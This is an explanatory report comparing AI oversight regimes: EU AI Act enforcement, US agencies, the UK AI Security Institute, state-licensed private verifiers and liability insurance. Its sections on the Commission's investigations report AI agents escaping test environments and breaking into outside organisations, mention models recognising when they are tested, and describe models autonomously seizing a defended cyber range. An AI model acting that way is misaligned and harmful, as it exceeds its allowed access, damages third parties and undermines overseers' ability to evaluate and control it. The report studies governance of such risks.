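### A diagnostic program under the same Act

Now suppose another company sells a program that looks for cancer in medical scans. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs a diagnosis normally needs approval from a notified body. This also makes the program high-risk under the AI Act, because the high-risk category includes AI in products that need an outside assessment under certain product safety laws. The notified body checks whether the program meets the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment, so the company doesn't need a second one.

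The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did with its breast implants. But the AI Act gives notified bodies more to lose. They can be fined as much as the manufacturer can if they neglect certain duties. The Commission can also investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt, and withdraw its designation if the country responsible does not act.

Some programs continue to learn after sale. Changes that the company planned and described in its original documents do not count as substantial and need no new assessment. Without this rule, a company might need approval for every small update. The drawback is that the notified body has to judge a plan for changing the program rather than the version that will eventually read a patient's scan.

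None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which made the changes, explains that the technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their systems for assessing conformity. Notified bodies for regulated products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, only about six months before the rules for those products take effect.

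Systems already on sale when the rules take effect have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could start selling a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 and avoid the requirements as long as it didn't change the design significantly. This gives companies a reason to release products early and then not improve them much.

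### Is an acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt doubt that complying with the Act would make a system trustworthy. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), they argue that the EU treats AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. After reviewing research on trust in AI in the public sector, they conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling its law. They warn that people's trust in the systems they meet may still not match how trustworthy those systems are.

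A system may pose a risk judged acceptable and still not be trustworthy. Suppose the hiring program wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants, and the company accepts this because human recruiters reject more. Employers may well agree. But an applicant might not, because she bears the risk and nobody asked her whether it was acceptable, especially if most of the people the program wrongly rejects are mothers returning to work.

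The Act's text partly supports the objection. Article 1 lists promoting "trustworthy" AI among the law's aims, but the Act never defines the word. Article 9 requires companies to reduce a high-risk system's risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges or whose interests count. For a hiring program, the company that wants to sell it makes the first judgement. The EU's ethics guidelines define trustworthiness more broadly, but the Act only encourages companies to apply them through voluntary codes of conduct.

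As well as requiring acceptable risk, Article 9 of the Act requires companies to eliminate or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, so they can't simply declare a large risk acceptable. Other articles require representative data, human oversight and explanations for people affected by a decision. A program that makes few errors overall could still break the Act's rules if its data isn't representative.

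The objection is therefore overstated if it means that the Act addresses only risk. It is more convincing as a criticism of who decides how much risk is acceptable. Any certifier needs some threshold, because every useful diagnostic or hiring program makes some errors. But the EU could let an independent body set the threshold, or require companies to consult the people who bear the risk.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

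Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, and the Commission enforces them through its AI Office. The strictest apply to models that may pose systemic risks. Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to be in this group. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks, which include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Developers must assess and reduce these risks, but do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

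The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself punishable. Before the Commission had these powers, the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Anthropic agreed in June.

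*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights and source code. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic offered it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from seeing the tests and training its next model to pass them, although the model might still recognise that it is being tested.

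If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the past year. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the law and sees a risk of serious damage.

### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Commission is also looking at Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

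Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, as a first step, the Commission had requested information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from some of the most advanced developers by early September. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). An independent evaluator with no legal power to demand more would have had to work with the documents the companies volunteered.

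On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, then, the Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

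The companies may have a strong defence. Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, and some lawyers think this covers the escapes because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act's wording partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did break into real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which does not describe an accident well. The exemption also ends when a model goes on sale, so whether it applies depends on whether each model was already available in the EU at the time. The Commission's best argument may be Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks from the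 models' development as well as their use. This requirement would be odd if the Act exempted everything that happens during development.

If the exemption covers the escapes, the EU can regulate a model that customers use but not the tests of its successor, however dangerous those tests are. The Commission could protect outsiders from them only if the law changed.

### How US agencies act case by case

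The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, although some states have passed or proposed rules on audits and private verifiers. Federal agencies deal with AI that falls within their usual work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, reviews AI that counts as a medical device.

Most AI devices reach the market because their makers show the FDA that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This is quicker than proving that a device works, but the decision then depends partly on how good the older device was. New kinds of device need a fuller review. In April 2024 the FDA authorised one of these, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses AI to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals had installed the first version of Epic's sepsis model without FDA review. US law exempts some software that only advises clinicians, and developers initially judge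 whether theirs qualifies.

The FDA's public list of AI devices grew from 950 in August 2024 to more than 1,250 by July 2025, according to *FDA Oversight* (2025) by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a US think tank. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 authorised devices and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Some recalls only involve a software fix, so a recalled device may still be useful. But the figures do show that the FDA's review misses faults that appear soon after doctors start using a device.

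The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers in most industries and can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

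The FTC's power over deception is most useful for checking whether a company has been honest. If a developer advertises a safeguard that doesn't work, the agency can compare the claim with internal documents the public never sees. A developer that promises less is harder to charge with deception. The agency could still challenge its conduct as unfair, but it would have to show that consumers suffered or were likely to suffer substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the harm.

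US agencies that act case by case can use powers they already have, without waiting for new standards. The FDA also has reviewers who know medicine, which a general AI regulator might lack. But these agencies cover only part of what AI does. A general-purpose model that isn't sold as a medical device does not need the FDA's approval, and the FTC usually investigates after something has gone wrong.

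### The UK AI Security Institute

A government can also test AI without regulating it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines advanced models, often before release. It depends on developers' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a company from selling one.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people or AI systems can practise attacks. The institute had strengthened this one's defences and had not planted any way to break in. Both OpenAI models took control of it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

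The models had advantages that a real attacker might not have. The institute switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company. It still shows significant progress, because as recently as April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

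The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models for cybersecurity. This confirmation is useful because the institute gains nothing from selling the models. However, it could not have kept them off the market, whatever it found. It can only warn the developer, the government and the public.

The institute can't punish developers, which may help it get access, because they have less to fear from showing it an unreleased model. Nuclear power had a similar division of labour, in which INPO's inspectors found problems and the government regulator could close the plant. The UK has an institute to test advanced models but no regulator with equivalent powers over them. If it created one, developers might become less willing to share models voluntarily, so the regulator would probably also need the power to demand access.

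### Capture, expertise and delay

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI companies could shape regulation because their experts help to write technical standards, they know more than the regulator about their own models, and they can offer the regulator's staff better-paid jobs. Large companies might also welcome expensive rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

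The EU has some defences against regulatory capture. The AI Act calls for a balanced representation of interests in standard-setting, and companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, so the Office can't easily claim that it didn't know. But none of this forces the Commission to act. Capture would be easier to spot if the Commission published its reasons whenever it declined to follow up an alert.

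Political pressure is a separate danger, because a regulator that is independent of companies can still fear a foreign government. According to The Next Web, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google about $1 billion in July 2026 under a law other than the AI Act. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that the US government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business. Both companies that the Commission plans to investigate are American.

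Even a determined regulator needs people who understand frontier models. Forty of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forty people would struggle to use employee-like access to several developers at once. The Commission has tried to make up for this by appointing 60 independent experts to its scientific panel, as its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* shows that most of them work in academia. They can help the Office ask better questions, but part-time advisers cannot replace staff who can spend months inside a developer's systems. The UK institute's cyber tests show that a government can build this kind of expertise.

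The AI Act's delay is harder to fix. Lawmakers adopted the law in 2024, but some high-risk products won't have to comply until August 2028. Industry critics argue that the law is already too burdensome and makes companies hire lawyers instead of engineers. A stronger argument for the postponement is that without standards, neither companies nor notified bodies would know what counts as compliance. Until then, existing laws on medical devices and discrimination still apply to diagnostic and hiring programs.

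General-purpose models change too fast for this pace. The escapes came to light in the summer, but the Commission may not open a formal investigation until January. By then the developers will have released newer models. The Commission could use its emergency power to keep a model off the market before a full investigation, but it would need evidence quickly. It is more likely to get that evidence if its own evaluators are already examining new models when something goes wrong.

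## How do state-approved private verifiers work?

Regulators are often slow to write technical rules and short of people who understand frontier models. Some writers therefore want governments to decide what AI systems must achieve and license private companies to check them. US lawmakers usually call such a company an independent verification organization (IVO). The EU's notified bodies are similar, but they check products against requirements that others have written. In the most ambitious version, the private companies would also design the requirements.

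### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments can't turn a goal like fairness into technical requirements for AI quickly enough, so they leave the details to private standards organisations. They object that most of the engineers on those organisations' committees work for the companies that will use the standards, and that some of the details are political. For example, one international standard offers statistical measures of bias, although courts and regulators decide what counts as discrimination in most of the economy.

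In a regulatory market for hiring programs, the work would be divided as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as no unjustified disadvantage for women or ethnic minorities. This can be a number or a general principle.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. One might examine training data, while another tests samples of the program's decisions.
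3. Companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It gets these powers from its contract with the client and from the government.
5. The government measures how well each regulator's clients achieve the outcome. It can suspend, restrict or revoke a regulator's licence if the results are poor.

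An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes this from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what regulation must achieve. Private regulators can make a profit, which Hadfield and Clark hope will attract engineers and investors. A company that regulates self-driving cars might build software that searches driving data for signs of danger. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments could develop such tools themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests suggest that this view is too pessimistic, at least for testing.

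### How verifiers could compete on leniency

Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency while the licence keeps their standards up. But if the government can't tell a thorough check from a careless one, regulators can also compete by being lenient.

Suppose a verifier has ten clients and spends $1 million a year checking each one thoroughly. If it does half the work, it spends $500,000 per client, and ten more companies sign up because they expect to pass. If it loses its licence at the end of the year, it gives up the profits it would have made from ten years of honest work.

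| | Fee of $2 million | Fee of $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from 10 thorough checks | $10 million | $2 million |
| Yearly profit from 20 lenient checks | $30 million | $14 million |
| Extra profit from one lenient year | $20 million | $12 million |
| Honest profits at risk over ten years | $100 million | $20 million |
| Chance of losing the licence that would deter leniency | Over 20% | Over 60% |

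At the higher fee, leniency is unprofitable if the verifier has more than a one in five chance of losing its licence. At the lower fee, that chance has to be three times as high, because an honest verifier earns so little that its licence is hardly worth protecting. Price competition, an intended advantage of the scheme, therefore weakens the threat of losing a licence. A government could compensate with large fines or a minimum fee.

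A government also has to catch lenient verifiers. Gujarat's regulator could strike off environmental auditors for false reports, but this power had little effect while hardly anyone repeated their measurements. A government could retest a random sample of the systems each verifier has passed. Hadfield and Clark suggest similar checks, such as auditing random transactions from the banks that a private regulator oversees.

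A verifier that expects to be caught may still expect to keep its licence. If only two firms can do the work, the government may hesitate to close one, because that could leave half the industry without a legal way to operate. To address this problem, Hadfield and Clark want each market to be large enough for several private regulators, possibly with a limit on each one's share, and they want clients to be able to switch easily. This might work for hiring software, but there may be too few frontier AI developers to keep several expert verifiers in business.

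Measuring outcomes is easiest when failures are common. A government could compare private regulators by the accident rates of the carmakers they oversee, as long as it allowed for the possibility that some regulators started with safer clients. But it can't compare verifiers by how many biological attacks their clients' models have assisted, because even one would be a disaster.

Hadfield and Clark give the example of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. A government would license red-teaming companies, and frontier developers would have to hire one. An expert group would decide whether each company's tests justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons. This seems sensible, but the group would be judging the verifiers' methods rather than their results, so the government would need much of the expertise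 it had hoped to get from the private sector.

### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar market that developers could choose to join. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, which would certify that a developer takes more care than the law normally requires. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misuse its models.

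If a criminal used a chatbot to write software that empties people's bank accounts, the victims might sue the developer for making this too easy. A certified developer would be protected from that lawsuit. The victims could still sue the criminal, who might be hard to find or unable to pay. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball would extend it to civil rights claims only if the private bodies also checked for bias.

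Ball would have the private bodies certify the whole company instead of each model, because developers update their models almost every week. The bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, who might face antitrust problems if they exchanged it directly.

Verifiers in this scheme would have a different reason to be lenient, because developers who dislike every available verifier can choose to go without one. Stronger legal protection would persuade more developers to accept a strict check, but it would also leave more victims without compensation if the check missed something. The developers most likely to face lawsuits would gain the most from joining, much as TRUSTe's seal was most useful to websites that people had reason to distrust. Ball's safeguards against a "race to the bottom" would have to deal with both problems.

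### California approves verifiers without requiring audits

California's SB 813 started out close to Ball's proposal. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, shows that it originally had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

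Legislators later removed this presumption. The version a committee considered in July 2026 would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write two sets of standards. One set would have covered compliance with state law, and the other would have described safety well above the legal minimum. IVOs would have specialised in the second set. On 24 August legislators removed the commission and its standards too.

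Governor Gavin Newsom signed the pared-down bill on 9 September. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can become IVOs and when they should lose that status. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

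No company has to hire an IVO, and the law doesn't require any evaluations to take place. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, therefore overstates the law when it describes it as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations". IVOs must send the state a yearly report on their methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include what they found in any AI system. The agency could therefore know a lot about how an IVO works without knowing how often it passes unsafe systems. The agency can consider misleading audit reports when deciding whether to suspend an IVO, but only if it finds out about them.

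Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that tests a model's hacking ability purely for research would probably not need to register.

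Registered auditors can't audit their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. They must keep their evidence for ten years, and their reports must disclose any important information they couldn't get. An earlier version of the bill banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bans people from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the client once the audit ends.

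To register, auditors tell the agency about their methods and any qualifications they hold, but they don't have to pass an examination. They are responsible for using competent staff. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the registry. California can therefore stop a bad auditor from working, which voluntary professional bodies can't do, but it may learn that an auditor is bad only after someone complains.

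Licensed accountants must register too, but they meet the rules on independence and audit reports by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids some duplication, because accountants already have a regulator that can take away their licence. But two auditors who do equally bad work on the same AI system could answer to different bodies.

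### Illinois requires audits without approving auditors

Illinois did roughly the opposite when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California and New York had already passed similar laws on frontier AI, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the audit requirements were dropped from both.

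The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must have relevant experience, but doesn't need a licence or the state's approval. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. As in California, payment can't depend on the result, though the developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

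The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it follows its own framework. The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover, but the developer still sets the thresholds, so it can make compliance easier by promising less. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which may expose weaknesses that checking its conduct against the framework would miss.

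The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and limit copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

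State officials receive the redacted copy as well. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full report. In an ordinary year, then, only the auditor and the developer may know what it contains. The developer has to keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The law exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

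This is a serious weakness because the developer decides what is "necessary" to remove and officials can't compare the redacted and full versions. When METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal risk report, the examples missing from the public version lowered their opinion of the company's monitoring. An Illinois official could miss similar evidence. A simple improvement would be to let the auditor publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

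A developer that fails to arrange an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, so the publicity may matter more than the fine.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. According to The X Radio, legislators amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Legislators also delayed the audits by a year.

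### Other states and the federal draft

Virginia's SB 384 requires officials only to study whether an IVO scheme would be feasible and what effects it would have. Connecticut's SB 5 authorised a pilot programme. A pilot could be more informative than a study, because officials would see which companies volunteer and whether different verifiers reach the same conclusion about the same system.

The most complete scheme is in the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft released in June 2026 by two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO to verify their compliance with the law and assess their safety measures twice a year, and give it access to staff, records and unredacted documents. The center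 would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general.

| Scheme | Status | Must developers hire a verifier? | Does government approve verifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Academic proposal | Yes | Yes |
| Ball | Academic proposal | No, but certified developers get legal protection | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from January 2028 | Yes, if large | No |
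| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if large | Yes |

The federal draft would combine Illinois's audit requirement with California's approval of verifiers. It would also let the government see the results, so officials would have a better chance of noticing a lenient verifier. But in July the bill was still a discussion draft, which has no legal force. If Congress passed something similar, Illinois could let developers comply with the federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal rules were at least as strict.

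### Amodei's proposals for outside testing

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for mandatory outside testing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI exponential*, which compares frontier models to aircraft. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Authorities would block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards.

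A policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay offers a remedy for the redaction problem in Illinois. The evaluator would read the developer's full risk report and publish a review that includes an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. The framework also suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common fund, much as the Gujarat trial paid its auditors.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The June essay concentrated on whether a model should be released, but the November plan would also cover what happens inside the company before release, when Claude and OpenAI's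 agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic has an interest in the design of rules it will have to follow. But the plan would let a government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to want. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by having people with no connection to the leading developers write the tests.

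### Are auditing standards ready?

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, was the outside group behind SB 813, known in California as the bill's sponsor. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal, although he wrote that his views were his own. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the bill and liked that the state would set goals and independent experts would check whether AI systems met them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements written into a law could be obsolete before they took effect.

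The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed AB 1405 because AI auditors lacked agreed standards. SB 813 then proposed a commission to write such standards, and the Chamber opposed that bill too unless legislators amended it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It argued that the commission's seven members could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards organisations can consult thousands of experts.

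This is a reasonable objection to that commission, but established organisations take years to write standards, and Hadfield and Clark found that those organisations' AI standards leave most technical details to each company. Removing the commission also left California with an awkward compromise in which the state will approve verifiers without official safety standards for them to apply. Working groups will help identify suitable standards, and the law requires these groups to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

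The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the removal of the commission but still opposed the bill. It argued that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification. It also objected that applicants need no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of their methods, so state approval might make poor auditors look credible. The law includes a disclaimer that the state does not endorse any AI system, but a customer who sees that California has approved the verifier may easily miss it. The agency could still address much of this criticism by setting demanding criteria before 2028.

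TechNet, another trade association, warned that each state would create its own rules. Hadfield and Clark think private regulators could reduce this problem. In their example, seven private regulators check facial recognition software by auditing its training data, testing its results statistically, or asking panels of people to judge them. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it accepts, so a software company can enter several countries by hiring one regulator that all of them have licensed. US states could do the same only if their requirements were similar enough for one verifier to satisfy them all.

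### Should verified companies get legal protection?

Developers may see little reason to pay for a voluntary check that could produce embarrassing evidence unless they get something in return. Legal protection is a large reward, and it could encourage careful developers to release useful products without fearing a lawsuit over every crime a customer commits. But if a verifier mistakenly certified an unsafe system, the people harmed by that system might have to bear the losses. That would be easier to justify if regulators knew that IVOs rarely passed unsafe systems, but nobody has evidence of this yet.

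SB 813's original presumption was weaker than Ball's protection, because an injured person could still win by proving that the developer had been careless. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove this anyway, but the presumption might have made it harder to prove, depending on how much weight courts gave the certificate.

Under the final law, a court can consider an audit that followed an identified standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This seems better while the quality of audits is unknown, because the court can ask what the auditor examined and whether that was relevant to the injury. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, for instance, an audit of its cybersecurity should count for little.

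The Business Software Alliance worries that this will make audits compulsory in practice, because a company without one might look careless in court. It asked legislators to state that going without an audit can't by itself prove negligence. The law rules out liability based solely on failing to follow a standard, but it is less clear about companies that never had an audit. Some companies may buy an audit as a precaution, and insurers that want verified information about AI risks could add to the pressure. SB 813 also leaves open whether an injured person could sue a careless IVO, as Elisabeth Schmitt tried to do with TÜV Rheinland over her breast implants.

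## Can insurers make AI safer?

An insurer that covers an AI system has to pay when the system fails, so it has a financial reason to find out how dangerous the system is. A verifier gets paid even if it passes an unsafe system, and may never hear of the harm. Some legal scholars hope that insurers' financial stake will make them better overseers of AI than governments. Others reply that insurance makes companies careless, and that insurers have already failed at a similar job in cybersecurity.

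### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Suppose the maker of a sepsis program buys liability insurance, which pays if patients successfully sue over cases the program missed. The insurer starts with underwriting, the decision whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. It can then influence the company in several ways:

- **Price.** It charges a lower premium if tests show that the program misses few cases.
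- **Conditions.** It covers the program only in hospitals that have first tested it on their own patients' records.
- **Inspection.** It examines the company's failure reports during the year.
- **Deductibles.** It makes the company pay the first $1 million of any claim, so that a lawsuit still hurts.
- **Refusal.** It declines to cover the program, which may put off hospitals that buy only from insured suppliers.
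- **Research.** It pays for studies of why sepsis programs fail, which can help all its clients.
- **Lobbying.** It asks the government to make a useful precaution compulsory, as US car insurers did with airbags.

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* also counts claims handling as regulation. An insurer can investigate an accident and refuse to pay a client who broke the terms of the policy.

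Unlike a regulator, an insurer can't fine the company or take its program off the market. If the law doesn't require insurance, a company that dislikes the insurer's conditions can go without it.

Insurance also weakens a company's incentive to take care, because someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer pays for every missed case, the company has less reason to spend money on testing. Insurers face adverse selection too, which filled TRUSTe's scheme with bad websites. If insurers can't tell which companies have poor programs, they have to charge everyone more, and careful companies may leave.

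CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't price the risks of generative AI because they can't see which models their clients run or whether the safeguards those clients describe are in place.

A third problem, which arises even without insurance, is that some companies can't pay the full damages they might cause. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and the damages it can't pay don't deter it. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, but it works only under certain conditions.

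### When compulsory cover makes a firm more careful

Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm next year. It could halve that chance by spending $20 million on precautions. The expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million, leaving society $30 million better off after the cost of the precautions.

But the firm can lose only its $1 billion. The precautions would reduce its own expected loss from $10 million to $5 million, so it won't spend $20 million on them. It won't voluntarily buy full insurance either, because that would cost about $100 million.

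Now suppose the law requires full cover, and the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects, with nothing added for overheads or profit.

| | Firm's expected cost without precautions | Firm's expected cost with precautions | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $10 million | $25 million | Nothing |
| Insured, but the insurer can't see the precautions | $100 million | $120 million | Nothing |
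| Insured, and the insurer cuts the premium | $100 million | $70 million | Takes the precautions |

Compulsory cover makes the firm safer only in the last case. If the insurer can't see the precautions, victims will at least get their money, but the accident is just as likely as before. The firm has slightly less reason to prevent it, because the insurer would now be the one to save the $5 million.

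The insurer doesn't have to measure the risk perfectly, because any discount above $20 million (40% of the true reduction in expected harm) is enough. But a deductible alone would not be enough. Even if the firm had to pay the first $1 billion of any claim, it would save only $5 million by taking the precautions, the same as when it was uninsured.

A firm with more than $4 billion in assets would take the precautions even without insurance, because halving a 1% chance of losing $4 billion is worth $20 million.

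### Regulation or damage control?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. In the condensed version published by the Cato Institute, a US think tank, they point out that officials are not paid according to how well their rules work, and often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate. But an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, and if it discovers a cheap precaution, it can require customers to take it, lower its premiums and attract its rivals' customers.

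Insurers can also leave more of the decision to the client than regulators can. A regulator has to decide whether every factory must install a certain device, but an insurer can offer a discount for installing it and let each owner decide whether it is worth the cost.

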